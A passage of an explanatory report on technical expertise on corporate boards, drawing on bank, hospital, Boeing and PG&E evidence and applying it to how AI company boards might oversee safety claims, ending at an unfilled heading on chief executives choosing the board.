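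State ownership could have caused both the weak boards and the losses. Hau and Thum try to deal with this by predicting each board's expertise from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which the chief executive controls. They find that higher predicted expertise still goes with lower losses, which makes it less likely that reckless chief executives picked ignorant boards. But this doesn't establish that expertise reduced losses if state ownership or political appointments also affected losses in other ways, which is easy to imagine. Hau and Thum describe observers who thought that state-owned banks lacked a sound business and bought risky securities in search of better returns. Such a bank might have lost heavily even with an expert board.

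Evidence from Spain supports the same view, but less strongly. *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) studied 30 Spanish savings banks from 2007 to 2009. According to a review by Hau, Radach and Thum, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024), more politicized governance was associated with worse changes in the banks' credit ratings but had no clear effect on lending or on the loans the banks ended up with. However, a board with fewer politicians does not necessarily have more bankers. The review also covers a later study of expertise itself, in which de Andres and colleagues (2020) found that experience of financial markets was associated with higher profits and greater efficiency in 45 Spanish savings banks from 2004 to 2010.

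Hau and colleagues conclude from their review that competent boards are generally associated with better bank performance. Many of the studies they list measure performance by profit, sometimes in years without a crisis, so some of the better performance may come from risks that had not yet caused losses.

### Lehman Brothers and the limits of independence

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, its board became the standard example of an independent board that did not understand its company. Ten of the eleven directors came from outside management. They included a retired rear admiral, a former chief executive of IBM, and Roger Berlind, whom the press often described as a theatre producer.

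But Berlind had also co-founded a brokerage firm, and Henry Kaufman, who chaired the board's finance and risk committee, was one of the best-known economists on Wall Street. Few directors had recent experience of the securities Lehman traded, but some did know finance. The risk committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported that managers had not told the directors about Repo 105, a transaction that temporarily took as much as $50 billion off the balance sheet at the end of a quarter. A more expert committee might have asked better questions, but it would also have needed to meet more often and get honest answers from managers.

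*Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. The paper attributes this partly to these firms raising more capital from shareholders while share prices were low, which made the firms' debts safer at the expense of existing shareholders. Depositors, or taxpayers who would have to pay for a rescue, might have wanted this, so the low returns don't necessarily show that independence failed. The same caution applies to the low crisis returns that Minton and colleagues found, although the thin capital and volatile share prices of the banks they studied suggest that those banks really had taken more risk.

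### Why the bank studies disagree

One explanation is that experts understood the risks and took them on the shareholders' behalf. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $90 million of it to depositors whom the government insures. A safe investment would turn the $100 million into $102 million, leaving shareholders with $12 million. A risky investment would turn it into either $120 million or $80 million, with equal probability. Shareholders would then get $30 million or nothing, an average of $15 million, so they prefer the risky investment even though its average return is $2 million lower. If it fails, the government covers the $10 million owed to depositors that the bank can't pay.

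A director who understands finance is better able to spot such opportunities and may see taking them as part of the duty to shareholders. This fits well with the American results, in which banks with more experts held less capital and did better until the crisis. The effect was strongest at larger banks, which had more reason to expect a government rescue. In a 2011 summary of their research, Minton and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that experts accepted more risk because they were familiar and comfortable with complex products. The researchers did not test which explanation was right.

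*Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, by Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas, found evidence against the shareholder explanation in a larger sample of 572 listed banks from 2001 to 2014. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors set higher capital targets and rebuilt capital faster when they fell short. The effect was stronger when regulators watched a bank closely and when the experts had more to lose from its distress, for example because they worked in finance. Experts may therefore use their knowledge to make a bank safer or riskier, depending on what they stand to gain or lose. The period may also matter, since many of the sample years came after the crisis, when regulators and directors had become more cautious.

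Risk-seeking banks may also have chosen experts. Banks with complicated products need directors who understand them, and these banks may take more risk whoever sits on the board. The link between expertise and crisis returns vanished in the full American sample after controls for real estate and other exposures, which gives this explanation some support. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had selected experts to rubber-stamp risky plans, but shareholders or existing directors who wanted more risk could have selected them and produced the same pattern.

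Gilani and colleagues address the selection problem by using differences in the local supply of potential directors. A bank may have more experts just because more of them live nearby, so this comparison depends less on the bank's own preferences. Their result on capital still held in this comparison. That weakens the case that experts generally cause thin capital, though it does not show what would have happened to returns in 2008.

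The studies also count different people as experts:

| Study | Banks | Who counted as an expert | What went with more expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | American, 2003–2008 | Independent directors with almost any job in finance, including teaching | More risk before the crisis, lower returns during it |
| Hau and Thum | 29 large German banks | Directors scored on banking and market experience | Lower losses in the crisis |
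| Gilani and colleagues | 572 American, 2001–2014 | Independent directors with financial expertise | More capital, rebuilt faster |
| Froneberg and colleagues | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004–2009 | Directors classified by profession, most often entrepreneurs | More risk, no better performance |

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015), in the last row, covers German supervisory boards in the years around the crisis, as Hau and Thum's study does, but its result is closer to the American one. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck suspect that the many entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Running a successful business may give a director both some financial knowledge and a taste for risk, and a study that counts such people as experts will measure the combined effect.

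In the American study by Minton and colleagues, only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers, while about a third held finance jobs at companies outside the financial industry. Someone who manages cash for a manufacturer may know little about mortgage securities. The German criteria, especially the one about American markets, came closer to the knowledge that mattered in 2008, but they were still based on work history rather than understanding. Past employment at the bank itself also qualified as expertise, though it can leave directors loyal to the bank's managers as well as teach them how the bank works.

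The banks also had different starting points. Many state-owned German banks had almost nobody on the board who knew financial markets, so a little expertise might have prevented basic mistakes. The larger American banks had plenty of skilled managers who wanted to take risks, and a board with more experts may have found their reasoning easier to follow and approve. If so, expertise protects a board much more against risks that managers have misunderstood than against risks they understand and want to take.

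### Regulators ask for more expertise

Governments acted before researchers had settled any of this. The Walker Review, a 2009 report for the British government by David Walker, a former regulator and banker, recommended that large banks set up a board risk committee separate from the audit committee. It also recommended that outside directors have more financial experience and spend more time on the job. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee with at least one expert who had managed risk at a large, complex firm. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

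These rules made a committee with a qualified member responsible for risk, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had done for accounts. Stulz and colleagues found no evidence that this made banks safer. They compared how banks with and without a risk committee in 2006 fared in the crisis, then examined how banks changed after adding a committee between 2003 and 2018. Banks with a committee didn't perform better or take less risk.

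Their explanation is that a good risk committee helps a board take the amount of risk it wants. Sometimes the committee will find that the bank is taking more risk than shareholders want and sometimes less, so there is no reason to expect risk to fall on average. Most of the banks the law covered had also set up a committee voluntarily, presumably because they found one useful. A committee can do harm if its members keep information to themselves or the other directors stop paying attention.

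The researchers also interviewed 20 chairs of risk committees. The chairs said that the full board of a large bank could never have given the same attention to everything the committee handled. They valued direct access to the bank's risk managers, including the chief risk officer. Many also dealt directly with government supervisors, who had considerable influence over the agenda. The supervisors put outside pressure on a bank's risk committee to be cautious, though evidently not enough to measurably reduce risk, and Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed in 2023.

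Since 2009, German banking law has set a broader requirement that supervisory boards as a whole have the knowledge, skills and experience to oversee management. The financial regulator, BaFin, can check members' qualifications. Hau and colleagues repeated the original survey in 2023 at the 17 banks that remained. Scores had risen only slightly, most of the banks with weak boards in 2008 still had them, and the state-owned banks remained far behind. BaFin had little basis for rejecting candidates under such a loosely worded standard, and had rejected very few since 2010.

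Hau and colleagues also point to Credit Suisse, which nearly ran out of cash in March 2023 after years of poor results. In 2015 its board had added Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, and promoted the head of a pharmaceutical company to vice chairman. One bank's collapse proves little about what caused it, but the appointments illustrate how a board of very accomplished people can still lack the knowledge it needs.

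### Expertise for judging AI safety claims

A safety claim about an AI model is mostly a forecast, like a bank's estimate of its risk. It predicts how the model will behave with millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it, from tests that cover a tiny fraction of what could happen. Bank directors can compare a forecast with decades of market prices and loan defaults, and clinicians and engineers have records of past accidents. Directors of an AI company have only a few years of experience, with models that differ considerably from the next one.

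Directors can check part of a safety claim much as they would check a set of accounts. They can check whether staff ran the tests that the safety framework requires, whether they applied its thresholds as written, and whether the safeguards were working when management asked for approval. Someone with a background in auditing could do much of this well. But the check is weaker than a financial audit because the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it, whereas no company can rewrite accounting principles to improve its own results.

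The harder part is deciding whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous capability if the model had one. This takes someone who has designed or run evaluations of AI models and would notice which methods the testers left out. A specialist in statistics or reliability could judge what a run of clean results implies about rare failures. Judging whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon requires knowledge of biology.

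Very few people have all the knowledge needed to oversee AI safety, so the American rule that a single person must have every attribute would not work well. The German rule, which requires sufficient knowledge across the whole board, fits better but proved too vague to enforce. A company could combine the two by listing the specific skills its board needs and naming a director who has each one. Where no director has a skill, the company could name an outside adviser whom the board itself chooses and pays.

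The bank studies also suggest that working in AI is too loose a definition of a safety expert, just as working in finance was too loose a definition of a financial expert. It would include investors, software executives and researchers who have spent their careers making models more capable. They may understand the technology very well without ever having tried to prove that a system was unsafe. But requiring direct experience in AI safety would shrink an already small pool of candidates, a problem the SEC faced with insurance accountants. The SEC responded by accepting people who could assess the work without having done it in the same industry. A board overseeing AI safety might likewise accept someone who has led independent safety reviews in another field and has since learned how AI evaluations work.

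Accounting experts also benefit from finding out when they were wrong. An AI company could give its directors similar feedback by retesting its released models after six months or a year, with better tools, and comparing the results with the original safety claim. If the new tests found a capability that the first ones had missed, the company would publish a correction, much as it would restate its earnings. Directors would learn which kinds of evidence tend to mislead them, and outsiders would learn which boards approve claims that later prove wrong. Retesting would not help with a model that had already caused a catastrophe, and managers would need some pressure to allow it, since every correction would embarrass them.

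Expertise does not ensure that a director will favor caution. The experts on American bank boards may have understood the risks better than the other directors did and approved them because shareholders stood to gain. A board that recruits an expert to judge AI safety claims therefore needs to know whether that person can evaluate the evidence and what he or she would gain from a release.

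## Technical experts on boards in medicine, aviation and power

While a bank board's mistakes mostly lose people money, people can die when the board of a hospital, an aircraft maker or a power company misjudges a risk. Regulators usually count these deaths, so research on such boards can use outcomes closer to AI safety than profit or restated accounts. The hospital studies are the most systematic, and most of them support having doctors on the board. Boeing and the Californian power company PG&E both added safety experts to their boards after disasters, so their records give some idea of what experts can do at a company that already has serious problems.

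### Doctors on English hospital boards

In *Clinicians on the board* (2013), Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas studied the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. Much like a company, each trust has a board of executives and outside directors. The researchers searched annual reports and websites by hand for directors who had trained as doctors, nurses or other health professionals. This gave them 240 observations from 2006 to 2009, each covering one trust in one year. On average, doctors held about 14% of the seats, and nurses and other clinicians held 12%.

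The researchers compared these shares with the quality rating that the regulator of the time gave each trust, from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent). Their model has this form, where j is any rating below the top one and γ_j is a threshold that the model estimates:

log-odds of a rating above j = β × (doctors' share of the board) + other factors − γ_j

In one of the fullest versions, β is 3.846. Suppose the doctors' share rises from 8.3% to 18.2%, which is roughly the difference between one doctor and two on a board of twelve. The log-odds rise by 3.846 × 0.0985, or 0.379, so the odds of a higher rating are e^0.379, or about 1.46, times as high. For a typical trust, the model predicts these chances:

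| Doctors' share of the board | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 4% | 19% | 54% | 23% |
| 18.2% | 3% | 14% | 53% | 30% |

Neither the share of nurses and other clinicians nor the share of outside directors had a significant effect on the ratings. Trusts with more doctors on the board also had fewer deaths than expected given their patients. By these estimates, the same increase in doctors was associated with a death ratio about six points lower, where 100 means as many deaths as expected.

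That effect is suspiciously large for one additional board member, and other differences between trusts may explain part of it. Well-run hospitals might find it easier to recruit doctors to their boards, for example. To test for this, Veronesi and colleagues compared each trust's rating with its board a year earlier, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a good rating drew doctors onto the board, but a trust that was well run throughout could have attracted doctors first and earned good ratings later.

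They also predicted the number of doctors from the chief executive's background and the size of the local population, assuming that neither affected quality directly. That assumption is doubtful, because a chief executive who trained as a doctor counts toward the doctors' share and could also improve the hospital by managing it well, whatever the rest of the board does.

The ratings relied heavily on trusts' own reports and were only weakly correlated (16%) with the death ratios. In the fullest versions of the model, the link between doctors and ratings is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. The link between doctors and deaths is statistically stronger. Since doctors on boards are linked to better results on two rather different measures, they probably do help, but by less than the estimates suggest.

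Most of the clinicians in the study were executives, including the medical and nursing directors that each trust was required to have. The results therefore apply more to inside directors with technical training than to independent experts. Veronesi and colleagues suggest that doctors inform the board's decisions and can persuade other doctors to carry them out. An AI researcher who also manages a safety team might likewise inform the board and persuade other researchers, but an outside academic would be less able to do either.

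Experts can also bring their own interests to the board. Veronesi and colleagues mention an earlier study of five cancer network boards, where some doctors put their own specialty first. A safety researcher on an AI company's board could similarly give too much weight to evidence from their own methods.

Other hospital studies mostly agree. The review *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* found that all but one of the studies it covered strongly supported having clinicians in leadership roles to improve quality of care. It also noted that doctors without management training may handle money less well. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* lists more mixed results, including a study that found no difference in death rates. Many of these studies are about chief executives or other managers, so not all of them apply to boards.

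Hospitals can also be excellent with few clinicians on the board. The Lown Institute's *Priorities on the Board* describes a study of top-ranked American hospitals, where health professionals held fewer than 15% of board seats and people from finance held 44%. These figures do not show that financiers improve hospitals, because they include no comparison with lower-ranked ones. A hospital's staff, regulators and professional traditions may keep patients fairly safe regardless of who sits on its board.

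### Boards that pay attention to quality

How a board spends its time may matter as much as who its members are. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed more than 700 chairs of American hospital boards. Fewer than half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities, and few reported any training in it. O'Reilly (2009) reports that only 44% said quality was one of the two main criteria for judging their chief executive.

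A survey reported by HealthLeaders found that the boards of high-performing and low-performing hospitals behaved very differently. Hospitals whose boards made quality a priority scored better on national measures of care. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether boards improved care by asking about it or enjoyed discussing quality because their hospitals were already good at it.

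A later survey by Jha casts some doubt on expertise as the explanation. It reached 132 of 171 English board chairs, who knew more about quality of care than American chairs and spent more of their time on it. Yet the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's performance was generally weaker in England. Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their own hospitals were, even though hospitals produce plenty of data that would have corrected them.

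In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) scored hospital boards on their attention to quality and use of clinical data, and scored managers on practices such as setting targets and monitoring results. Hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, against 2.70 for the others, according to Relias Media. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and better-managed hospitals gave better care. These results fit the idea that boards affect patients through the managers they supervise, but it could equally be that good managers give their boards better data.

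Committees may help boards focus their attention. Researchers at AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, and their colleagues found that hospitals whose boards had a committee devoted entirely to quality had better care and lower death rates. The results were better still when the chief medical officer sat on the committee. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests that a specialized committee and an inside expert can complement each other.

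### What Boeing's board knew about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, and *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) details what the board had and had not heard. The judge had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, and the directors settled before a trial could test them. But much of the account draws on Boeing's own emails, presentations and minutes.

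Many of the directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise. Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist, had been on the board since 1997 and was its lead director until April 2018. David Calhoun, a private equity executive, succeeded him. Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chairman and chief executive, had worked at Boeing since 1985 and so knew its engineering well, but he was also the person whose judgment the other directors most needed to check.

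Boeing's board had five committees, and none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on production and finance. The company had an internal Safety Review Board, but it dealt with middle managers and had no way to report to the directors. Employees' safety complaints did not reach the directors either.

In August 2011, Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an older design with larger engines. According to three people who were there, no director asked whether the engines would affect safety. Boeing had to mount them differently on the wing, which tended to make the nose rise too far. Engineers added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, but it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the aircraft into a dive. Airlines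 and others reported more than 216 failures of such sensors between 2004 and 2019.

Boeing's analysts concluded that a failure of the MCAS software could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within four. Managers had already rejected a proposal to add a check on the sensor because of the cost and the extra pilot training. A board member with experience of aircraft design might have asked managers what would happen if the sensor failed, but only after learning that MCAS existed.

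The first crash gave the directors an obvious reason to ask. Their responses, as Zurn describes them, were slow:

| Date | What happened | What the board heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, killing 189 people | Management tells the board nothing for a week |
| November 5 | Boeing is already revising MCAS | Muilenburg emails directors that the fleet is safe and does not mention the software |
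| November 12–13 | A newspaper reports that Boeing withheld information about MCAS | Muilenburg tells directors that the report is false and blames the crew |
| November 23 | | Directors may join an optional call, which produces no minutes |
| December 16–17 | | The board spends five minutes on a legal memo that includes the crash |
| February 25, 2019 | | The board decides to delay any investigation of its own |
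| March 10 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people | |
| March 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds the aircraft | The board discusses grounding it for the first time |

Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate. Directors could have understood it without an engineering degree, but Zurn mentions no message that passed it to them.

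At least one Boeing director, Arthur Collins, knew how to run a board that put safety first. He had helped lead the medical device maker Medtronic, where he opened every board meeting with product quality and safety. On March 15, 2019, two days after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, he proposed that Boeing's board devote a whole meeting to quality. In the same message, he said the board had not lost confidence in management and that he saw no systemic problem. He seems to have acted on his Medtronic experience only after the second crash.

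Boeing's board failed mainly at the first of the four steps set out earlier, because the evidence did not reach it. Experts might have noticed that they were hearing nothing about safety and demanded information. But even a board of engineers would have had little to judge if it had relied on Muilenburg's emails.

### The duty of oversight

The shareholders based their case on the duty of oversight, which Delaware's Court of Chancery described in the 1996 *Caremark* case. The duty requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on its warnings. Directors can breach it by utterly failing to set up such a system, or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have.

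For years the duty rarely caused directors trouble, and Zurn repeats an old description of it as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, strengthened it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had spread listeria, a bacterium that causes dangerous infections. Three people died, and the company had to recall all its products.

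Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, as Willkie (2019) notes. According to Mondaq, the complaint alleged that tests and inspections had found increasingly severe problems before the outbreak, and that the board had no record of discussing them. The court rejected the directors' argument that they did not need their own system for monitoring safety because government inspectors visited the factories. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that following regulations does not mean the board itself is monitoring safety.

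Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, yet the board had no committee for it and received no regular reports on it. Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, since the board also failed to treat the first crash as a warning. The directors and officers agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

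After these cases, a Delaware board needs a reliable way to learn about the risk that could destroy its company. A committee with a written mandate, regular reports from managers, and a channel for serious complaints would help a great deal. The board also needs to keep records, because Zurn inferred that favorable information missing from Boeing's documents did not exist (Weil, 2021). The same law covers Anthropic and OpenAI, and a dangerous model could plausibly threaten them as much as a faulty aircraft threatened Boeing.

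But neither case requires directors to judge the risk well. They are liable only if they act in bad faith, meaning they know they are neglecting their duty. An AI company's board could have a safety committee, read every evaluation and discuss the evidence at length, yet still approve a dangerous model because no director sees that the tests were too easy. Those directors would almost certainly have met their duty of oversight. They might have breached it if they had never asked for the evaluations.

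The duty therefore makes it more likely that evidence reaches the board, but does little to ensure that anyone there understands it. It also protects the company and its shareholders, and benefits the public only indirectly. Shareholders normally sue after the damage has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. A board worried about lawsuits might even focus on keeping thorough minutes and leave the hard technical questions to management.

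### Boeing with experts and a safety committee

In April 2019, soon after the second crash, Boeing's board set up a temporary committee to study how the company designed and built aircraft. Zurn notes that only one director attended more than half of the committee's eighteen fact-finding sessions. That August, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, production and operation of Boeing's products. Muilenburg began to receive detailed weekly reports of possible safety problems. He later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the aircraft after the first crash.

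Boeing's new directors brought much more relevant experience. Admiral John Richardson, who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, joined in 2019. David Joyce, the former head of the engine maker GE Aviation, and Stayce Harris, a retired airline pilot and Air Force inspector general, joined in 2021. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* now require at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

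These reforms did not prevent another serious failure. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. Nobody died, but it could have been much worse if someone had been sitting beside the panel or if the aircraft had been higher. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and not put the bolts back. Boeing could find no record of the removal.

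Directors can't inspect bolts or ask about a removal that nobody recorded, but this board could have asked how often workers departed from procedures, whether the company recorded repairs reliably, and whether inexperienced staff were under pressure to work too fast. Some directors knew enough to ask these questions. Whether they did, and what managers told them, is not public.

An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the earlier crashes reported to the FAA the following month. It did not investigate the Alaska Airlines accident, so its findings are separate evidence about the company. More than four years after the safety committee was formed, the panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and found that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

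The accident shows that experienced directors and a dedicated committee were not enough to fix the problems in Boeing's factories, at least in their first few years. Boeing may have needed longer to recover from decades of putting production first, and it might have been even less safe without the new directors.

Boeing then had its board pay more attention to safety again. The safety committee met twelve times in 2024, as often as the full board, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*. Boeing added Bradley Tilden, a former chief executive of Alaska Air Group, to the board and the committee in December 2025 (Boeing, 2025).

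Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires the committee to have at least three independent members, with relevant expertise "to the extent possible". The company's chief engineer and chief aerospace safety officer must brief it on significant safety events at every meeting. At least twice a year, the committee reviews the FAA's safety orders for Boeing aircraft and how the company handles employees' reports. It can hire outside experts at the company's expense and advises on how safety should affect executives' pay.

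By 2026, eleven of the twelve nominees for Boeing's board were independent. Boeing's *Proxy Statement* counts eight with safety expertise and six with deep aerospace experience. Five have engineering degrees. The FAA had restored some of Boeing's authority to issue safety certificates for its own aircraft, which suggests that the regulator saw improvement. But serious accidents are so rare that a couple of years without one would be weak evidence of improvement.

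### PG&E and the definition of a safety expert

Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the company, later listed four fires between 2015 and 2018 that killed another 103 people. The deadliest was the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 86 people by the commission's count.

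The commission had already begun to examine PG&E's board. A consultant's report in 2017 made 61 recommendations about the company's safety culture, and PG&E accepted them all. When a consumer group questioned whether the directors knew enough about safety, PG&E's witness replied that the critics did not understand the directors' "significant safety expertise" and described the backgrounds of three directors. Under questioning, the witness could not say what safety training or experience any of the three had. Allen (2018), in *Decision Ordering Pacific Gas and Electric Company to Implement the Recommendations*, concluded that PG&E appeared to have overstated the directors' safety expertise. The commission adopted the decision three weeks after the Camp Fire began.

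PG&E entered bankruptcy in January 2019 and replaced much of its board that spring. The company told Courthouse News that the new directors were industry leaders who had dedicated their careers to safe and reliable service. Representatives of the fire victims argued that PG&E had still not shown that its directors had significant public safety experience.

In 2020, the commission used its power over the bankruptcy plan to write a definition. The chair of the utility's board, the chair of the board's safety committee and at least one other director had to meet criteria for safety expertise. The commission listed three areas:

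- preventing or limiting wildfires
- operating a gas distribution system safely
- managing risk across a company, including cyber security, or nuclear safety

PG&E wanted to broaden the list to include general experience running utilities and large organizations. The commission refused because it did not want to "dilute the meaning of safety expertise".

The commission also required all directors except two executives to be independent. It told PG&E to count ties to investors against candidates and to prefer people who were new to the board. At least half of the directors had to live in California, and PG&E had to favor candidates from its service area. Some local power agencies had argued that directors who breathed the smoke and lost electricity themselves would take safety more seriously. The safety committee gained oversight of PG&E's plans to prevent wildfires and to cut off power in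 dangerous weather. An outside safety monitor would report to the commission.

PG&E did appoint specialists. In 2025, Cheryl Campbell chaired both the utility's board and its safety committee. She had developed gas safety management programs at another energy company, Xcel Energy, according to Fintool's *Cheryl Campbell*. PG&E (2025) describes the committee's six independent members as having expertise in wildfires, emergency response and public safety. It also credits them with more than 100 years of combined experience in safety governance, though a combined total gives little information about what any one member knows. According to PG&E (2026), the committee still had six members, on a board of thirteen.

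PG&E's safety record since the board reforms is mixed. The company left bankruptcy in July 2020. That September, a tree touching one of its power lines started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In 2021, a tree touching another line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The new board had little time to prevent the Zogg Fire, but the Dixie Fire came a year after the reforms. PG&E's equipment has not caused another fire as deadly as the Camp Fire, and the company reported in early 2026 that its wildfire risk had fallen for a third year, according to Quartr's *PG&E (PCG) Proxy Filing summary*. That is the company's own measure, and fires also depend on the weather.

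Even if the improvement is real, the new directors may explain only part of it. The commission imposed $1.937 billion in penalties for the 2017 and 2018 fires (YubaNet, 2020), and PG&E cleared trees, inspected more equipment and shut off power more readily. A board with less expertise might have approved the same measures under that much pressure. The case is more useful for showing how to require expertise. PG&E could call almost any distinguished executive a safety expert until a regulator specified which subjects the expertise had to cover and someone asked the company's witness for details.

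### What directors in these fields can rely on

A director with technical training in one of these industries can draw on a long record of past failures. Engineers have known for decades that one faulty sensor should not be able to crash an aircraft, so a director who learned that MCAS depended on a single sensor could have objected without new tests. AI developers know of some recurring failures, such as users persuading a model to ignore its safeguards, but a director may still have to judge whether the testers have considered the right danger.

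Incident data help directors check what managers tell them. Hospitals treat enough patients to compare actual deaths with expected ones, airlines report faults that don't cause accidents, and power companies record the fires their equipment starts. AI companies can collect similar data on common problems, such as how often a model follows a harmful request, but some misuse leaves no trace the developer can see.

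Regulators give directors a source of information that does not depend entirely on management. The FAA must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, and the CPUC can demand documents, impose penalties and set conditions on who joins the board. American AI developers do not need a regulator's certificate to release a model. But even a strong regulator needs honest information. Boeing's technical pilots misled the FAA about MCAS, and the agency removed mention of the software from the report that determined how pilots would train. A regulator with less experience of AI than the companies it oversees would be easier to mislead.

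Without these supports, expertise is more valuable on an AI company's board, because directors have fewer outside facts to check a safety claim against. It is also less reliable, because a doctor on a hospital board can learn from thousands of past cases, while an AI specialist may be judging a danger that has never occurred.

AI companies could still borrow some practices before the science matures. They could record near misses and show them to directors, or start each board meeting with safety, as Collins did at Medtronic. California requires power companies to report every quarter what the board's safety committee recommended and how far the company has followed its earlier recommendations, according to a filing by PG&E (2026). An AI company could publish a similar list, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see whether the experts on its board were asking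 for anything and whether management was acting on their requests.

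## Executives as directors

An inside director can be a board's best source of information, as the medical directors of English hospitals may have been. An inside director can also control what the board hears, as Boeing's chief executive did. A board whose only insider is the chief executive depends heavily on one person's account.

### What insiders add and what they cost

A chief scientist who attends the meetings where staff argue over a model's test results knows which objections managers left out of the board's papers, which may be all that outside directors see. Inside directors also watch the chief executive at work every day. Posner (2017), summarizing research on the subject, explains that a chief executive who is the only insider can more easily blame others for poor results and take too much credit for good ones.

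Giving another executive a board seat also lets outside directors get to know a possible successor. They can challenge a chief executive more easily when they have seen a competent replacement at work. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Dangers of lone insider boards* suggests that other executives may be the best check on a chief executive. When talented executives leave, it can be a sign that they distrust the chief executive's judgment or ethics.

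The drawback is that an inside director's pay, promotion and job usually depend on the chief executive. An executive who contradicts the chief executive in a board meeting still works for that person afterward. Chief executives know this and may favor loyal colleagues for the board.

### Why a chief executive may keep a board uninformed

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model how chief executives decide how much to tell their boards. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice, but also gives the board information it can use to intervene. Independent boards monitor more closely, so the chief executive may tell them less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendlier to management.

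A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let k be the probability that an informed board overrules the chief executive, which rises with the board's independence. Good advice is worth a to the chief executive, and being overruled costs c. A chief executive who reveals everything expects to gain a − kc, while one who reveals nothing gains zero. He or she therefore reveals the information only if:

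k ≤ a/c

For shareholders, good advice is worth A, and an informed board adds M when it overrules a self-serving decision. An uninformed board gives no useful advice and adds only m when it intervenes, because it often picks the wrong moment. The value of the board to shareholders is:

V(k) = A + kM if k ≤ a/c, and V(k) = km if k > a/c

Suppose that a = 3, c = 10, A = 4, M = 10 and m = 2. These numbers are invented.

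| Chance that an informed board overrules (k) | Chief executive's gain from revealing | Reveals? | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Yes | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | Yes, just | 7 |
| 0.5 | −2 | No | 1 |
| 0.9 | −6 | No | 1.8 |

Shareholders do best with a board that overrules the chief executive three times in ten. A tougher board would serve them better if it were as well informed, but it will know less.

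This argument for a friendly board assumes that the chief executive is the board's only source of information. If another executive tells the directors everything, the board's value is A + kM at any level of toughness, so the best board always overrules self-serving decisions and is worth 14. A board can also be friendly without having more executives on it. A retired friend of the chief executive would be just as reluctant to intervene as an executive, but would know much less.

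The simplified version also assumes that the chief executive loses nothing by staying silent. But a board that must approve each release could refuse until it sees the test results. If the chief executive would lose 8 by missing the launch, revealing the results is better than staying silent even when the board is certain to overrule, since being overruled means a loss of only 7. The chief executive could still choose which results to show.

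Tougher boards can sometimes demand information. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies generally became more transparent when forced to add independent directors, except where managers were secure in their positions. An AI company led by a powerful founder may be an exception.

### Chief executives who help choose the board

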